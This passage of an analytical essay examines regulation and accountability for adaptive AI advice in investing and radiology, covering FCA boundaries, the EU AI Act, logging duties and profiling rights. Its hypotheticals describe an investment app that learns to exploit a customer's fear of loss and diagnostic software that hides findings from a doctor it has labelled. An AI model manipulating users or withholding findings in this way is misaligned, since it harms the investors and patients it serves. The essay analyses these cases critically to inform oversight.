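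Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said in October 2026 that only 40% of people who use AI for advice recognise that they have no recourse if something goes wrong. COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice* (2026) quotes her as saying that the FCA's answer is "not simply to expand our remit, but to make the existing boundary clearer". The FCA has asked AI providers for clear and consistent disclaimers. These might correct users' false belief that they have recourse, but would still leave them with nowhere to complain.

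Mills recommended in July 2026 that the FCA review general chatbots within three to six months. Under the plan described in Retail Banker International's *UK financial services AI adoption plan*, the results of such a review would inform the Treasury's work on the boundary, which only the government can move. Hassans argues that regulating every general model as an adviser would be unworkable and would probably lead the models to refuse questions about money. People who cannot afford an adviser would lose most. Hassans also raises the narrower option of permission to advise on defined products or to defined customers, which a regulator could widen as evidence accumulated.

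### What the AI Act leaves out

Investment advice is not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Once the Act's requirements for human oversight apply, a bank will therefore have to meet them when it uses AI to decide whether a customer can borrow £5,000, but not when it uses AI to recommend where she should invest £50,000. MiFID II still applies to the investment recommendation.

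The listed uses can shut people out of loans or insurance, which helps explain why legislators chose them. But they mostly involve assessing the decision subject. The list does not cover systems that learn how to persuade an investor, which can also do serious financial harm.

### When the system learns what pays the firm

An adviser who earns a commission has a reason to recommend products that pay higher commissions. Adaptive software can create the same conflict without anyone intending it. Suppose a firm earns money on every trade, and its app tries several messages on each customer and keeps the one most likely to lead to a trade. The app will learn how to make each customer trade more, perhaps by showing one customer news about rising shares and another warnings about missing out.

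In July 2023, the SEC proposed rules for conflicts of this kind. Brokers and investment advisers would have had to check whether the technologies they used to predict or guide investors' behaviour put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, and to eliminate any such conflict or neutralise its effect. The proposal was stricter than the SEC's usual interpretation of fiduciary duty, which often lets an adviser keep a conflict if the client gives informed consent after full disclosure. The stock-ranking experiment suggested that disclosure may do little to counter a tailored message.

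Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) reports that the SEC withdrew its proposed rules on predictive data analytics, along with 13 other proposals, on 12 June 2025. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the commission does not intend to issue final rules and would need a new proposal to regulate in this area. Critics had objected that the proposal defined the technologies so broadly that it could cover ordinary spreadsheets. The older duties still apply, but a regulator or client has to show how they cover a system that adjusts its messages to each investor.

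General chatbots could develop similar conflicts outside financial regulation. Mills mentions that they might earn money from users' financial choices through referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing. A chatbot that received £30 whenever a user opened a particular savings account would have much the same conflict as a salesman on commission. Rules on financial promotions might apply to such a chatbot, but Mills recommends that the FCA examine how those rules work in a continuous conversation.

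### What automated advice has done for investors

The best-known field studies predate 2025 and examined automated portfolio tools, not chatbots with memory. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied an Indian broker's clients who began using a tool that proposed portfolios based on their holdings and preferences. Those who had owned only a few stocks diversified more, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Clients who were already well diversified traded more but gained little. The tool also reduced some common mistakes, such as selling winning shares too early and holding on to losing ones.

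Rossi and Utkus (2024) found similar benefits in *The Diversification and Welfare Effects of Robo-Advising*, which examined a large American service that combined automated and human advice. Investors who had previously managed their own money moved from individual shares and expensive funds into cheaper index funds, and took less unnecessary risk. People who sign up for such a service may differ from those who do not, so neither study is as strong as a randomised trial comparing advice with no advice. Both suggest that tailoring a portfolio can help, particularly when the investor starts with a poor one, but they do not show what happens when a system also learns which arguments persuade that investor.

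Evidence about chatbots is much weaker. Rahman and colleagues cite a NerdWallet survey in which nearly a third of Americans who had followed financial advice from generative AI said that it had hurt their finances. One in five had acted on the advice immediately, without asking a follow-up question. These are the respondents' own judgements, and some may have blamed the AI for a fall in the market. The survey also cannot show how they would have done with a human adviser or with no advice, which was probably the realistic alternative for many of them.

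### A suitable fund, sold through fear

Suppose a woman of 50 keeps £20,000 in a savings account that pays 2% a year while prices rise by 3%. She has other savings for emergencies and won't need this money for ten years. A regulated firm's app recommends a cheap, cautious fund that any competent adviser would consider suitable. From her past behaviour, the app has inferred that she fears losses and responds to warnings about them. It therefore tells her what she will lose by staying in cash, but would tell a more confident customer what they might gain by investing.

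After ten years, her £20,000 will buy what about £18,140 buys today (20,000 × (1.02 / 1.03)¹⁰), a loss of about £1,860. If the app tells her this and explains just as clearly that the fund could also fall, it probably breaches no duty. The loss is real, and someone who worries about losses would want to know about it.

Now suppose the app says inflation will take more than £5,100 of her savings. That figure is right only if her account pays no interest. The fund still suits her, but the message is misleading. It would breach the EU's separate requirement that information be fair, clear and not misleading, and it would also be hard to defend under the Consumer Duty or the American rules.

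The hardest version of this case is one in which the app's figure is correct. The app shows her the £1,860 loss in red every evening and puts the fund's risks on a page she rarely opens. It has not recommended an unsuitable product, so it does not breach the suitability requirement, but it might breach the EU's duties to communicate fairly and act in the client's best interests. In the US, the firm would face the greatest risk of liability if it earned more when she left her savings account and had not dealt properly with that conflict of interest. Without a conflict or a misleading omission, a breach would be hard to prove.

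The Consumer Duty fits this case best. It requires firms to act in good faith, and the FCA's Handbook lists exploiting customers' emotions or behavioural biases to create demand for a product as an example of bad faith. The firm could argue that she needed a push to make a sensible decision. A single accurate warning might support that defence, but hiding the other side of the comparison from someone known to be anxious does not.

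The EU AI Act also bans some manipulative systems, including those that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but that list does not include an ordinary fear of loss. The Act's broader ban on manipulative techniques applies only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, which is hard to show when the product suits the customer.

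The firm's knowledge of her fear also raises doubts about its recommendation. If she is likely to panic and sell when the fund first loses value, even a cautious fund may be wrong for her. A firm that used her fear to choose its message but ignored it when assessing her risk tolerance would have failed to use relevant information about its client, and could breach the suitability requirement.

Suppose the fund suits her but falls by 15% in the first year, and she claims the £3,000 she has lost. In an English court, she would have to show that she would probably have stayed in cash if the firm had presented the choice fairly. Assume the app's wording worked as well as the tailored arguments did in the stock-ranking experiment, so that 59 customers in 100 bought the fund instead of 35, and that it deterred nobody who would otherwise have bought. Then 24 of the 59 buyers, or 41%, bought because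 of the wording. That is less than half, so without other evidence about her, she would lose, and so would every other buyer in her position, even though the firm had changed the decisions of 24 customers in every 100. A regulator could act on that figure without knowing which customers they were.

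## Accountability: records, tests and who must answer for what

Unless a firm kept records of what each customer saw and did next, a regulator could not discover that the wording of the firm's app had changed the decisions of 24 customers in every 100. A hospital needs the same kind of records if its software shows different things to different doctors. Without records, a court may still order someone to pay, but nobody can properly explain to the patient or customer what happened.

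*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a regulator or a manager, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information, but it need not be a formal penalty. Bovens notes that ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but can still be very effective at getting people redress.

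Transparency alone is therefore not enough. If the provider of Dr Ames's software described its rule for hiding findings on its website, nobody in particular would have to examine the rule. The provider would be accountable if a regulator could ask why the rule treats a missed bleed and a false alarm as equally bad, and could order a change if the answer was poor. (In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an organisation. A hospital with a frank and conscientious manager may have the virtue only until she leaves.)

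### Compensation without an explanation

Suppose Ames's hospital settles her patient's claim. He gets his money, but the settlement may not include an explanation of why her screen was blank. The provider may never have had to justify its rule, and the software may not show her the next bleed either. Strict product liability doesn't necessarily help, because a claimant who doesn't have to prove carelessness has less reason to ask what the provider knew.

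Sometimes nobody owes compensation because everyone took reasonable care. Even then, the patient may want an explanation, and a regulator may want the rule changed.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the European Commission's AI Office most of what Bovens requires of a forum. For the systems it supervises, the office can demand explanations, question staff during inspections, order a company to keep its data and impose fines. National authorities would normally supervise software like Ames's. But no authority can ask about a hidden finding if it has no way of learning that the finding existed.

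### What a record has to contain

To reconstruct a decision made on adaptive advice, an investigator needs to know which software was running, what it had stored about the user, what it showed and withheld, what it would have shown a default user, and what the user did. A default user here means a doctor about whom the software has stored nothing. With invented details, the records for the two doctors might look like this:

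| | Dr Ames, at night | Dr Byrne, next morning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions of the model and support policy | Model 4.2, policy 7 | Model 4.2, policy 7 |
| State of the profile | Labelled as prone to accept wrong advice, with the responses behind the label | No such label |
| Shown and withheld | One uncertain finding, withheld | The same finding, shown |
| What a default user would have seen | The mark | The mark |
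| What the doctor did | Viewed the scan for 70 seconds and reported no bleed | Enlarged the marked area and reported a bleed |

Without the first row, the hospital might assume that an overnight update had improved the software. The second and third rows show that the software made the same finding both times but labelled only Ames. The fourth shows that the software changed its usual display for Ames but not for Byrne. The last row helps to judge her reading separately from the screen she was given, since 70 seconds is easier to defend than four.

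The software has to save the profile as it stood at the time, because Ames may have lost the label by the time the patient complains. Her current profile would then suggest that she had seen the mark.

An expert who replays the case for a court, with and without the saved profile, also needs a working copy of the old software. Even then, a replay could give a different result if the system chooses some support at random, as one version of Modiste did about one time in ten. The record should therefore include the support the system chose and the probability of that choice. A chatbot's wording also varies between runs, so an investment app would need to save the message it sent.

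A complete record would at least show that Ames never had the chance to accept or ignore the mark, though not whether she would have caught the bleed if the mark had been on her screen.

### What the AI Act requires firms to log

The EU AI Act's main logging rule, given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must identify the people who verified a match.

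The article doesn't mention user profiles like the one Ames's software uses. A regulator could argue that the logs must still cover them, because a rule that hides findings from some doctors may create a risk that the hospital can't monitor without knowing whom the rule affects. But a provider could log only "no marks displayed" and claim that it had recorded the event. The technical documentation would not fill this gap. According to the European Commission's *Recital 71* page, it covers matters such as the system's algorithms, testing and limitations. It should therefore describe the rule, but it would not show which label Ames had on a particular night.

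Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that providers have a matching duty. Six months is short for medicine. In Medical Protection's hypothetical case, the missed lung cancer came to light six months after the X-ray, when a hospital that kept its logs for the minimum period could already be deleting them. The period arguably has to be longer for software whose errors surface late, but under the Act, hospitals must work that out themselves.

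The logs may also be split between two organisations. If the software runs in the cloud, the provider may hold the profile and the hidden finding, while the hospital holds the viewing times and Ames's report. Matching these records could be difficult unless both organisations use the same case number and synchronised clocks.

The Digital Omnibus did not rewrite Articles 12, 19 or 26, but these articles will apply to software like Ames's only from August 2028, as will the Act's rules on human oversight. A system already on the market by then falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Relabelling a doctor probably wouldn't count as a design change, so software that a private hospital bought in 2027 might never have to keep these logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

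Investment advice is outside these rules because it isn't on the Act's high-risk list. MiFID II requires investment firms to keep enough records for a regulator to check their conduct. Those records should include the recommendation, but MiFID II doesn't clearly require a firm to record what arguments its app would have shown a different customer.

### Why an average is not enough

Records of single cases explain what went wrong in those cases, but a hospital has to compare results across many cases to find out whether an adaptive system works. Even then, an overall average can be misleading. Suppose a new support policy makes 80 daytime doctors four percentage points more accurate and 20 night doctors six points less accurate. If each doctor sees the same number of patients, average accuracy rises by two points, even though patients who arrive at night get worse care than before.

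The hospital should therefore break down its results by user, by the display each user gets, and by groups of users and patients. Some of these checks need sensitive data, such as ethnicity. The Digital Omnibus extends to deployers a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

Ratings of the AI may not show a hospital or firm whether tailoring has changed users' decisions. In the stock-ranking experiment, tailored arguments changed people's rankings without detectably changing their opinion of the AI. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring changes in decisions alongside users' ratings. An investment firm could compare what first-time investors choose when they see tailored messages and when they see a default message.

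### Twenty cases are too few to label a doctor

Results for a single user are much less certain than they look. If a doctor accepts 8 of 20 wrong recommendations, her measured overreliance rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. She could therefore be fairly careful, or she could be accepting most of the wrong advice she gets.

(The lower limit is the rate *w* for which the probability of at least 8 acceptances in 20, the sum of C(20, *k*) *w*ᵏ(1 − *w*)²⁰⁻ᵏ from *k* = 8 to 20, equals 0.025. The upper limit comes from the matching sum from 0 to 8.)

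In the invented figures for Ames's software, 4% of scans have an uncertain mark and no bleed, so she would have to read about 500 scans to collect even 20 wrong recommendations. Narrowing the interval to ten points either side of 40% would take about 92 wrong recommendations, or 2,300 scans.

Suppose 200 doctors each accept 25% of wrong recommendations in the long run, and the software labels anyone who accepts at least 8 out of 20. About 20 doctors would get the label by chance. They would accept an average of five of their next 20 wrong recommendations, even if their screens stayed the same. If the software did change their screens, the provider could mistake this drop for proof that its rule worked.

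A system can guard against some of this by combining a doctor's record with those of her colleagues. If it counts their 25% average as another 20 cases, its estimate for the doctor with 8 acceptances in 20 cases becomes (8 + 5) / (20 + 20) = 32.5%. Labels based on this estimate are more cautious, but the system will also take longer to identify a doctor who really does accept too much.

Testing a group of doctors is easier than testing one. A hospital could keep a randomly chosen half of its labelled doctors on the default display and compare how many bleeds each half misses. If hiding uncertain findings raises missed bleeds from 2 in 20 to 8 in 20, as in Ames's case, the hospital would need about 32 such bleeds under each display to detect the increase (with 80% power at the 5% level). That means roughly 3,200 scans per display, which 20 doctors together could read far sooner than one could.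 The hospital could use the result to decide whether to keep the rule, but not to determine whether the label was right for Ames.

### Who should answer for what

It makes sense for each party to answer for what it controls. A party can explain only the decisions it made, and whoever demands the explanation can prevent the next error only by reaching someone who can make changes.

| | Answers for | Should be able to show |
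| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | The rule for adapting to users | Why the rule hides findings, how it weighs errors and how each display performed in tests |
| Deployer | Enabling the rule and monitoring it | Who approved it, what it told the doctors, and results by display and group |
| User | Her judgement on what she was shown | How she read the scan and why she reached her conclusion |

The technology consultancy Cognizant (2026) proposes a similar division of responsibility between developer, hospital and clinician. It adds that clinicians can hardly answer for defects deep within a system unless they can see how confident the system is. Ames could not even see that the system had found anything. Faas and colleagues recommend making clear to the people who oversee AI where their responsibility ends, partly so that they do not become scapegoats.

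Article 26 requires deployers, such as the hospital, to assign oversight to competent people with the authority and support to do it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organisational chart does not prove this. The hospital should be able to say who the reviewer is, what she may decide, what triggers her intervention and who she passes problems to. For the rule on Ames's screen, the trigger might be any rise in missed bleeds among labelled doctors. If the hospital then had reason to think the software was dangerous even when used as instructed, Article 26 would require it to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

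Control is often shared, which makes responsibility harder to divide. Suppose the provider lets hospitals set how heavily the software weighs a missed bleed, and Ames's hospital keeps the default. The provider can answer for choosing that default, and the hospital for keeping it. Ames's clicks also shaped her profile, but she had no say in what the software did with them.

EU law deals with one kind of shared control by moving the provider's duties to another organisation. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that an organisation can become a provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system, putting its own brand on it or building an agent for a high-risk purpose. Under the Digital Omnibus, the original provider must then give the new one technical documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly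 ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. This works when one company takes over from another, but it is less useful when two companies keep adjusting the same system. A patient shouldn't have to work out which of them to ask. The hospital could answer to the patient first and get the rest of the explanation from the provider under their contract.

Cost is a weaker objection to the records than to the tests. If each record took 10 kilobytes, a hospital with 100,000 scans a year would need one gigabyte of storage a year. Ames's software had already found the bleed, so recording what a default user would have seen would cost almost nothing. A chatbot would have to write a second answer, which might double the cost of each reply, but doing this for only one conversation in 20 would still let the provider monitor the chatbot's effects. Expert review of decisions costs much more, because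 it takes doctors away from patients.

Privacy is the hardest objection to answer. A record of every suggestion a doctor accepted or rejected is also a detailed file on how she works. A hospital could use records that name doctors only to investigate complaints and incidents, log who opens them, and give its monitoring team only group results. But if only two doctors share a label, the result for that group reveals a lot about both of them.

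### Seeing, correcting and switching off a profile

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, reliability or behaviour. Ames's label fits this definition. In the EU, she could ask for a copy of the data held about her, including the label, and the UK has similar rules. The United States has no general federal law of this kind, although California gives employees some rights over data their employers hold.

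Correction is simple if the software credited Ames with a colleague's click, but harder if she disputes the label itself. In 2017, in a case brought by Nowak, a trainee accountant, the EU's Court of Justice held that exam answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, but that a candidate could not use the right of correction to change wrong answers after the exam. By analogy, Ames could not delete the record of wrong advice she had actually accepted. She could reasonably ask to see the cases behind the label and the uncertainty around the estimate, and to be assessed again.

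She might not have the right to switch off the adaptation. The GDPR lets people object to some kinds of processing, but an organisation can continue if it has compelling grounds, and a hospital might cite patient safety. That argument would be weak if the hospital had never tested the adaptation rule. If it had good evidence that the rule protected patients, it could refuse to let her turn the rule off but still tell her that it was on.

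An investor managing her own money has a stronger claim to a switch that turns personalisation off, because she bears the loss. But a single switch would also stop the app from considering her debts and retirement date, and the resulting advice might not suit her. She needs to be able to let the app use those facts in its recommendation but forbid it to use her personality or fears to choose its arguments. Rahman and colleagues also propose giving users control over personalisation and showing them how the AI uses their information.

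### Reliance scores as evidence against staff

A hospital that keeps reliance scores may be tempted to use them to allocate shifts or decide on promotions. The AI Act does not forbid this, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists AI intended to allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour, or to monitor and evaluate their performance, as high-risk. Some listed systems can be exempt from the high-risk rules if they do only minor tasks. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace* notes that systems that profile people cannot use this exemption.

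The examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page suggest which workplace systems count as high-risk. A law firm's system that scores associates' working habits and allocates work by that score is high-risk. Software that assesses progress in voluntary training and gives feedback only to the employee is not high-risk. Neither is an app that suggests busy areas to food couriers, partly because it keeps no register of who accepted or rejected its suggestions.

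The last example is awkward for accountability, because a proper record of adaptive advice is such a register. Software that uses the register only to support doctors might still fall outside the employment category, though Ames's software would remain high-risk as a medical device. If managers began to rank doctors by their scores, the employment rules would probably apply as well, and the hospital would then have to inform staff and their representatives before using the system. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects, such as removing a doctor from the night rota.

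The case for letting managers see the scores is that a doctor who accepts almost all of the software's marks may endanger patients. But if 20 of 200 equally careful doctors can get the same label by chance, the label is poor evidence for discipline. Doctors on busy night shifts may also see harder scans and have less time to check the marks. Under a fair compromise, a high score could lead a senior colleague to review the doctor's cases, and any disciplinary decision would rest on that review. The hospital would have to keep this use separate from training, since doctors who expect punishment have more reason to game their scores.

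A bank, by contrast, could use the same records to press its advisers to agree with the software. If the software ranked expensive funds first, a manager could use the records to identify advisers who often chose cheaper ones. An adviser who knew her bonus depended on agreeing with the software would have good reason to accept its suggestions, whether or not they suited her clients. Anyone investigating a client's complaint would then need the bank's bonus rules as well as its logs.
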